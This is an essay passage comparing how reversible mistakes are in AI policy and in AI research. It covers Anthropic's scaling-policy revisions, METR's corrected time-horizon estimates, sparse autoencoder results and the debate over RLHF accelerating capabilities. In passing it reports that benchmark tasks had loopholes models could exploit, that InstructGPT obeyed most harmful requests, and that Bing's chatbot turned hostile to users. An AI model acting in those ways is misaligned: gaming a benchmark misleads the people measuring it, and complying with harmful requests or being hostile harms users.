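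That is a reasonable guide for lawmakers. A regulator can still use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which companies to question first, but not to conclude that a model below it is safe. The threshold does most harm if officials treat it as a safe harbour, or if legislators attach expensive duties to it and then do not update it for twenty years.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels used in labs that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger security and stronger protection against misuse. The company was concerned with catastrophes caused directly by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

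Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level. Anthropic (2023) called the policy a public commitment and promised a formal process for revising the levels. It also reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor recklessly scaling up its own models. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic described the pledge as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The pledge was still in version 2.1 of the policy, in March 2025.

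The promise did change the company's behavior. To meet the requirements for the third level, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material about biological and chemical weapons. It activated them in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threats in question did not warrant such protection. That may be correct, but the company was both setting the standard and working to meet it.

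### How version 3.0 changed the promise

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced the general promise with a narrower one that depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still commits to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

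Anthropic's pause pledge no longer covers a close race with a careless competitor. That is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most, because the competitor could take its customers and its lead.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The overall risk depends on all developers, so if the careful ones stop while the others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and governments had turned from safety rules towards competitiveness. Some of the planned safeguards might also be impossible for one company, since a RAND report on protecting model weights had judged that security against the most capable states was not currently possible. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

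In return, Anthropic took on new duties to publish safety goals, report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some cases have outside experts review those reports. These duties could turn out to be more useful than a promise the company might never have had to keep. They give outsiders more information, but they don't stop the company from training a model.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety pledges were worth anything. Someone who had worked on the policy replied in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise it and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author conceded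 that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself irrevocably.

Both sides can be right. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it complied with the policy's formal terms. But employees, customers and legislators had treated the pause as a promise that would hold even when it was hard to keep. By its own account, Anthropic changed it before facing the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead.

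Anthropic cannot undo the old policy's effects outside the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may change the framework, but they must publish the new version and justify it within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore makes part of Anthropic's approach compulsory without requiring anyone to promise a pause.

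### What an easy exit costs

Biden's order and Anthropic's pledge were both easy to undo, but that helps only if people undo bad rules more often than good ones. Suppose a new rule has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. On average, it does 2 units of good a year. If officials end it after one year when it proves harmful and keep it for twenty years when it proves good, the expected benefit is 116 units. If a new government ends it after one year whether it is good or harmful, the expected benefit is only 2 units. That is less than the 40 units expected from a rule that nobody could remove for twenty years.

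The order's history looks more like cancellation than correction. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it, and Trump did so on his first day in office, before anyone could have learned much from the reports. The repeal also fits what Lewis found about agencies when the presidency changes party. Anthropic's revision owed more to experience, since the company could point to two and a half years of testing, but the company also had a commercial interest in the result.

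A company will keep a voluntary promise as long as keeping it harms the company less than breaking it. In 2023, Anthropic's promise was easy to keep because no model was near the level that would have required a pause. It was due to become harder to keep as models became more capable and competitors caught up, while the harm from breaking it, mainly to the company's reputation, had no reason to grow as fast. A rule that is this easy to cancel will tend to look solid for years and then fail once it starts to restrict the company. A statute can punish a company that breaks the rule and also slow its competitors, so the company loses less ground by pausing.

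Later events count partly against this pessimism. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models in its own AI research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay a proactive step and said that no particular safety risk had caused it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had listed its shares less than two weeks before the announcement, so it risked disappointing investors. A company can evidently pause without a binding promise, and since April the policy had explicitly allowed Anthropic to do so.

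Competitors and regulators still cannot base their plans on a pause that Anthropic may end at any time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the company's voluntary steps, proposed legislation to require risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development. Amodei also hoped to formalise the voluntary steps over time. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic's standard was high enough for others to copy. He wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

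There are options between a rule that one person can cancel in an afternoon and a statute that takes a decade to amend. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, but the company may publish a change on the day it takes effect. If Anthropic had to give six months' notice before weakening a safeguard, it could still correct a mistaken rule. Dropping a good rule under competitive pressure would be harder, and competitors, employees and legislators would have time to respond.

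## Correcting a mistaken finding: time-horizon measurements and retracted papers

The usual case against policy work also assumes that better papers soon replace mistaken ones. Correction is sometimes quick and easy, as with a well-known measurement of AI progress that its makers fixed in March 2026. But in other fields, scientists keep citing papers for years after journals retract them.

### How METR turns tasks into hours

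METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests what AI models can do on their own. It expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model usually finishes faster than the person.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of these and had each AI model attempt every task about eight times. Then they fitted a curve to each model's results:

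Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

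### A new set of tasks and a mistake in the curve

METR has changed these estimates twice in ways that matter here. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It also removed or rewrote tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes a model could exploit.

| Model | Horizon on the 2025 tasks (minutes) | Horizon on the 2026 tasks (minutes) | Change |
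|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Time-horizon estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured, so anyone comparing a newer model with one of the other 19 has to compare results from two different sets of tasks.

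On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its time-horizon measurements. Its software had been penalising steep curves when it fitted β. This technique, called regularisation, is meant to keep a curve from following noise, but it made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

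A small error in the slope can have this much effect because the strongest models complete most of the tasks in the suite, so METR has to estimate their horizons largely from tasks that are easy for them. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks. Its horizon is four hours if β is 1, but four hours and 40 minutes, or 17 percent more, if β is 0.9.

METR announced the correction itself. Alexander Barry, who wrote its detailed account, does not say who found the mistake or when it began. It had probably stood for about a year, because Kwa and colleagues had already listed regularisation among the settings that hardly affected their result. They were checking the growth trend and were right about it, but the check was little help with the exact horizon of a model near the limit of the test.

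The correction was small compared with the uncertainty METR already knew about. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time, had a measured time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, but Barry found that leaving out the tasks METR had published would cut this to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent. If horizons double every 131 days, a 20 percent error moves a forecast by about six weeks.

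METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data, so outsiders can look for further mistakes:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.
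- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

Most of Barry's alternatives instead pointed to shorter horizons. Forecasters mostly use the growth rate, which has held up better than any single model's score.

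### Who had used the old numbers

METR had added Opus 4.6 to its chart only eleven days before the correction, but the chart received some of its most excited coverage in that time. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), published on February 25, reported that the new results had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked". METR announced the fix on social media and in the update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where casual readers of the February news were unlikely to look.

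Specialists adopted the corrected figure easily. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR researcher, raises a January forecast for the best time horizon by the end of 2026 from about 24 hours to more than 100. The post gives the corrected value for Opus 4.6, about 12 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), but the uncorrected value would have led to the same revision.

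Other forecasts depended on the values from before the fix. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* used the January numbers to argue that horizons were growing tenfold a year, and took this as a sign that artificial general intelligence might be about three years away. The penalty had raised the strongest models' scores and tended to lower the weakest ones', so it slightly exaggerated growth. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, also drew on METR's measure. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, reports that the *AI 2027* team called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The team has since published new forecasts. Most forecasters correct an input this way, replacing the old forecast but leaving it online.

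The mistake mattered more for work on how success falls with task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) used METR's original results to study this decline, including the gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent success horizons. The penalty had widened that gap for strong models.

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, appeared a month before the fix. It said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, which is in line with METR's horizons at 80 percent success. The fix generally raised those horizons, so the statement was, if anything, too cautious. An annual report's numbers also stay in place until the next edition, even if their source is corrected.

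No government had to change a rule, because the AI laws in the previous sections set their thresholds by training compute, revenue or use, and none mentions a time horizon.

METR has found it harder to correct what people think the number means. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors complained that many readers overstated the number's precision and mistook a time horizon for how long an AI can work independently. Witkin thinks the tasks are too unrealistic to support the conclusions people draw from them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

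METR responded to some of this in its next update, in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models had to design tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result is evidence against reading the old chart as a measure of research ability in general, but people who read it that way may not hear about it.

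### Sparse autoencoders

A method can also prove less useful than researchers hoped, even when no paper about it contains an error. Sparse autoencoders are a recent example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

When a language model processes a word, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, each of which usually reflects several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Researchers train it to reproduce the original numbers closely with as few features as possible. Many of the features match concepts people can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or faulty computer code. After promising papers in the autumn of 2023, many safety researchers hoped to use these features to detect deception or dangerous intentions.

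Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that had not appeared in the training examples. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a much older method that takes less compute and learns a weight for each of the model's internal numbers.

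The linear probe did almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector built from about twenty features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where a method that had isolated the right concept should have had an advantage. Training the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

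*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provided similar evidence. It tested sparse autoencoders on 113 classification datasets, under difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data. The autoencoders sometimes outperformed simpler methods on a single dataset but had no consistent advantage over them. The two research groups shared some members, so this was not a fully independent check.

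Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the negative results concerned only cases where researchers already know what to look for, and so can label examples and train a probe. Sparse autoencoders may still help researchers search a large collection of texts for patterns they don't expect. DeepMind's team had found them fairly useful for noticing flaws in datasets. In December 2025 DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a larger collection of sparse autoencoders and similar tools for outside researchers. Researchers had narrowed their hopes for the method since 2023, but nobody had shown that it was worthless.

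DeepMind's researchers needed nobody's permission to change direction, and other groups were free to ignore them. In Schubert and Garfinkel's terms, the direct cost of returning was very low. But DeepMind could not recover the computation and time it had already spent. The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, took more than a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3, according to the paper describing the release. Dozens of researchers had also spent up to eighteen months on the method, in a field with few experienced people.

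Nobody can say how much better the researchers would have done working on something else. Some might have improved linear probes, which already existed, and others might have pursued a worse idea. The field also learned something from the research, including where the method fails. If the work did harm, it did so by displacing better work, which is hard to count because the better papers were never written. An advocate who spends two years on a bill that never passes does the same kind of harm.

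### Citing withdrawn and failed findings

METR and DeepMind both revised their own work, in a small field where many of the people involved read the same websites. Science as a whole has a worse record of correcting mistakes.

Journals retract papers whose findings are unreliable, whether because of fraud or honest error. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) studied 7,813 retracted biomedical papers and 169,434 citations of them. For some citations, they could also examine the surrounding sentences. Only 722 (5.4 percent) of the 13,252 passages written after a retraction acknowledged it. Researchers generally cited the papers the same way after retraction as before.

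These numbers overstate the damage somewhat. A citation in a list of background reading may have no influence on the new study, and some authors had probably finished writing before the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider also found that old retracted papers eventually stopped attracting citations. In Aird's terms, a retracted paper's influence ends mostly by fading, and active correction adds little.

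Journals do not usually retract a paper just because another team repeats the experiment and gets a different result. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers three large projects that repeated published experiments. The original result held up in 39 percent of 100 psychology experiments, 61 percent of 18 economics experiments, and 62 percent of 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Papers whose results did not hold up had on average 153 more citations than those whose results did. The difference did not shrink after the failures became public, and only 12 percent of later citations of the failed findings mentioned the failure.

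Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to more interesting results. If so, the findings most in need of correction would also be the most popular, which would be a problem for a field that relies on new findings to supersede old ones. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by only 5 to 9 percent compared with a successful one, a reduction too small to distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3 percent of articles citing the original study also cited the replication.

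The worked example at the start assumed that people correct a mistaken paper at a rate of 0.4 a year and that its influence fades at a rate of 0.1 a year. That correction rate now looks optimistic. If it were only 0.05, the paper's influence would last nearly seven years after the mistake was discovered instead of two, and its total harm would rise from 5 units to almost 10, which is still far below the law's 125.

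### Errors in machine-learning papers

Biomedicine and psychology may be poor guides to AI safety research. Machine-learning researchers often publish their code, and they post papers online where they can replace a faulty version the same day. People who try to use a method that doesn't work also tend to find that out.

Outsiders can often repeat the work, though far from always. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reported that he tried to reproduce the main claims of 255 papers without using the original code and succeeded with 63.5 percent. A failure does not prove that a paper is wrong, because the authors may only have left out a detail.

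In the more recent *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used a language model to search AI papers for objective errors, such as faulty formulas or numbers that contradict each other. They reported an average of 3.8 errors per paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 suspected errors they checked. Many of the errors were minor, and the study did not measure how many had misled anyone. But cheap software like this could help people notice mistakes in papers sooner. There is no equivalent tool for the effects of a new statute.

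The field is less well equipped to publicize corrections. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed that machine-learning conferences set up a "refutations and critiques" track because they have no established process for correcting the papers they accept. A researcher who disproves a conference paper has to publish the refutation as new work and hope that the original paper's readers see it.

### When correction works

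The METR fix went well partly because somebody could run the analysis again. Other findings can become too old to check while they still influence people. In an earlier experiment, METR had found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. METR reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that when it tried to repeat the study with newer tools, some programmers declined to take part or kept back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Others were running several AI agents at once, so the time spent on a single task no longer meant much. METR concluded that newer tools probably do speed programmers up, but that its original design could no longer measure by how much.

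People who use a finding also have to hear that it was corrected. METR keeps its old and new estimates side by side on one page, and regular users return to it. A retracted medical paper exists in thousands of saved copies, and its readers have no reason to look it up again. Laboratories could easily do the same as METR for the measurements that others rely on most.

Even if everyone hears about a correction, it may come too late if people have already based something hard to change on the original finding. Suppose a legislature had required safety audits for every model with a time horizon of at least 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed an audit in February 2026 but not in March, when its measured time horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes because METR had removed a penalty from its software. The model's developer and the regulator would then have had a reason to fight over a statistical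 setting, and a later correction in the other direction could have come after the model's release.

In March 2026, METR could change its time-horizon numbers without asking anyone to give anything up. Results are harder to correct when they are part of binding rules, as with radiation doses, or when companies have adopted a method because it improves their products.

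## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a safety method that improved products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers who worried about machines pursuing the wrong goals made it work for modern AI, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. The main results held up, so there is no mistaken finding to correct. Critics complain that by making chatbots good enough to sell, RLHF may have hastened the arrival of AI that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

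Researchers call this a capability externality, meaning a gain in what AI systems can do that comes as a by-product of safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives RLHF as its example. In 2022, Habryka ranked alignment research as less risky than policy advocacy, but he was comparing bad projects in each field, so his ranking doesn't cover RLHF, a good project that may still have done harm.

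### Training on comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score, called a reward. A programmer can easily write a reward for winning at chess, but not for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. If the reward leaves something out, the system may score well without doing what the programmer wanted.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, cited this problem as a reason for recent concern about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours. They let people define the reward by comparing examples. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices:

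Chance that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If the reward model gives attempt A a score of 2 and attempt B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The robot or game-playing system then practises using scores from the reward model, which can judge far more attempts than a person could watch.

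People judged less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, even though it was unclear how to write a reward for that task by hand. Other researchers had been training simpler systems on human feedback since at least 2009. Christiano and colleagues saw their main contribution as making the approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks.

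OpenAI then applied the method to language. GPT-3, its largest language model in 2020, had learned to predict the next word of internet text, so it often ignored instructions or made things up. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, retrained it in three steps and called the result InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
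2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. The final training of the large InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

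Raters judged how well each answer did what the user wanted. The training mostly made the small model's existing abilities easier to use, and did not make it more knowledgeable than the large one. For a company selling access to a model, making existing abilities easier to use can be worth as much as adding a new one.

Ouyang and colleagues presented the small loss in performance as good news for safety. They called any performance lost by making a model behave as intended an "alignment tax", and warned that companies might not adopt a method with a high tax. They also acknowledged that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse. InstructGPT obeyed most harmful requests, and when told to be as biased as possible it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

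ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI said it had trained the chatbot with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, growing faster than any earlier consumer application.

### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team there. In January 2023 he defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as training AI on tasks whose results people cannot easily judge. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail.

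Christiano did not think the work had accelerated AI much. RLHF is a fairly simple idea, and he thought companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

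The InstructGPT results only partly support him on imitation. Raters clearly preferred the full method, choosing it 73 percent of the time over a baseline trained only to imitate human answers, but imitation had already produced much of the improvement over GPT-3. We also can't tell from this figure how many customers would have stayed away from a chatbot trained by imitation alone.

Christiano also argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated what AI systems could do, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt once they noticed. Researchers call this unnoticed capability an overhang. Christiano later estimated roughly that if AI looks a year more advanced today, powerful AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because building computers and training staff still take time. If a year of safety work close to the arrival of powerful AI is worth two years of it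 now, the half year gained later makes up for the year lost now. He still thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful on balance.

### The critics

Habryka replied in the comments that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of this effect and said he had been warning for two years that the method would remove an obstacle to commercial use.

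Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, anyone could talk to it in a browser, and most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. OpenAI's own products allow a rough comparison of models trained with and without reinforcement learning. One of its 2022 models had learned only by imitation, including imitation of model answers that people had rated highly. Its successor, released just before ChatGPT, had also gone through reinforcement learning against a reward model. Side-by-side comparisons that Christiano had seen showed real but modest differences, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

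In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that sometimes turned hostile towards its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as a sign that imitation alone could not produce a commercially viable chatbot. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the imitation training badly. The episode could not settle this disagreement as long as the training method was a guess.

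Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they agreed on what to count. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that figure as plausible and guessed that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building powerful AI and worried that more companies would join the race. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, Christiano's range becomes 0.5 to 2 weeks and Habryka's becomes 4 to 8 weeks.

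The strongest published criticism came from Conjecture, an AI safety company. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) rejects the idea that others would soon have done the same work, because few researchers work at the frontier of machine learning and they were under little market pressure before ChatGPT. An idea that looks obvious could therefore have gone unused for years. The post also argues that small early gains compound, and that many researchers who each dismiss their own contribution as small can together cause a large acceleration. It counts closing an overhang as advancing capabilities. Since money and prestige already reward capability work, it argues that any safety project that also advances capabilities needs an overwhelming case.

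Commenters pointed out that the argument about compounding is weaker than it sounds. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and one paper immediately raises it by 10 percent. Every later milestone then arrives about 50 days sooner, whether it was one year away or ten, even though the absolute gain in capability keeps growing.

Compounding matters more if the paper changes the rate of growth, for instance by attracting new companies. If progress became permanently 1 percent faster, a milestone ten years away would arrive about five weeks sooner, and one twenty years away about ten weeks sooner. Habryka's worry about a race is about the rate of growth, so it is more serious than the idea that an early gain compounds by itself. Nobody has measured whether RLHF changed that rate.

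### Why nobody can withdraw it

In Schubert and Garfinkel's terms, RLHF has zero reversibility. If OpenAI retracted its papers and shut down ChatGPT tomorrow, the method would still be in use everywhere else. An engineer who has read a description of RLHF can rebuild it from memory, whereas copying a language model requires its weights.

A method that works is harder to abandon than one that doesn't, because its users lose something by giving it up. DeepMind's researchers benefited from moving away from sparse autoencoders because a simpler tool did better. A company that gave up RLHF in 2023 would have had a worse product than its competitors, so even one that regretted the method's effect on the race would have had a strong reason to keep using it, much as Anthropic was reluctant to pause while others went ahead.

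Developers have since changed the method, for example by letting AI models make many of the comparisons, and they may eventually replace it. Replacing it would not restore the situation before RLHF either, because developers will stop using RLHF when they have something that makes their models at least as useful. In the worked example, by contrast, the harm from a mistaken paper ends once people stop relying on it.

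However, safety researchers are responsible only for the difference they made, like the campaigners in Aird's example. If another laboratory would have developed RLHF a year later, safety researchers gave the world one extra year of it, plus whatever that head start set in motion. With the worked example's notation, and r and f no longer relevant, this gives:

Expected harm = h × (years by which the method came early) + s

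If RLHF did 10 units of harm a year and came half a year early, the first term would be 5 units, the same as the total for the mistaken paper in the example. So an effect can be small even if it can't be reversed. The result would be very different if s were large because RLHF had started a race that would otherwise never have happened.

### How early it came

The older experiments with human feedback suggest that someone else would soon have found the method. Christiano also pointed out that ChatGPT probably came from John Schulman's team. Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would have done this or something equally good anyway.

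Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that the method would speed up commercial use. He also wrote that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system by the time of ChatGPT was Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind had in fact trained a chatbot, Sparrow, with RLHF by September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on applying the method to language models, had moved to DeepMind by then, so Sparrow is poor evidence of independent discovery.

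Almost everyone who applied RLHF to large language models before 2023 therefore seems to have had some connection to the original group. This could mean that others would have needed years to do it independently, or they may have seen no need to repeat work that OpenAI was already publishing and would have started quickly otherwise. A delay of several months to two years seems plausible, but this can't be checked.

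### Whether the head start mattered

The benefits and harms of the early work both depend on how much sooner RLHF arrived because of it. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that doing things sooner is the main effect of most research. That is a fair reply, but it means he cannot dismiss the harm on the grounds that RLHF was coming anyway and still count the benefits in full.

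His better argument is about timing. From 2017 until about 2021, RLHF was worth little to companies because language models were too weak to sell to many people, but safety researchers could already study it. If companies would have started using RLHF in 2022 even without that research, the early years were nearly all benefit. Habryka is closer to the truth if they could only use it then because safety researchers had spent five years making it practical.

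Neither side has shown which of these happened. Their estimates of how much preparation time was lost because of ChatGPT run from about a week to about four months, and all are guesses by people who had already taken a side. A few weeks are unlikely to decide whether the world is ready for powerful AI, although they matter more to someone who thinks very little time remains. Since a statute can set an industry back by years, a loss of that size would not make this research riskier than a bad law, even though nobody can undo it.

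### Withholding safety research

Nobody can withdraw a useful method after publication, so a researcher who fears its effects has to decide beforehand whether to publish it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results private unless it decided to release them. Withholding a result keeps the choice open, because it can still be published later.

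Withholding an idea does little harm if others will find it anyway. A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) reasoned that if an idea is essential for building advanced AI, somebody will eventually publish it. Safety researchers can then discuss it openly, and until then they can keep thinking about it in private. Conjecture adds in its post that a single group can advance capabilities without asking anyone else, so the unilateralist's curse applies.

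Christiano proposed a way to estimate how much safety researchers should worry about this, which *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* (2023) sets out:

Harm from acceleration / benefit of safety research = A × B × C

A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, B is how much their safety work speeds up capabilities compared with working on capabilities directly, and C is the harm from a month of faster capability progress divided by the benefit from a month of faster safety progress. Christiano suggested 1 to 10 percent for A, 10 percent for B and 10 for C. The harm is then 1 to 10 percent of the benefit, which is worth considering but rarely decisive. He thought avoiding every topic with possible commercial uses would do much more harm.

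An average like this can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose nine safety projects in ten do nothing for capabilities, while the tenth advances them as much as a capabilities project would. B still averages 10 percent, but for the tenth project it is 100 percent, and the harm is between 10 and 100 percent of the benefit. A single rule for all safety research would be too strict for most projects and perhaps too lax for that one. RLHF may have been such a project, and there were warnings. By March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had reported that it improved the model's helpfulness more than making the model 100 times larger did.

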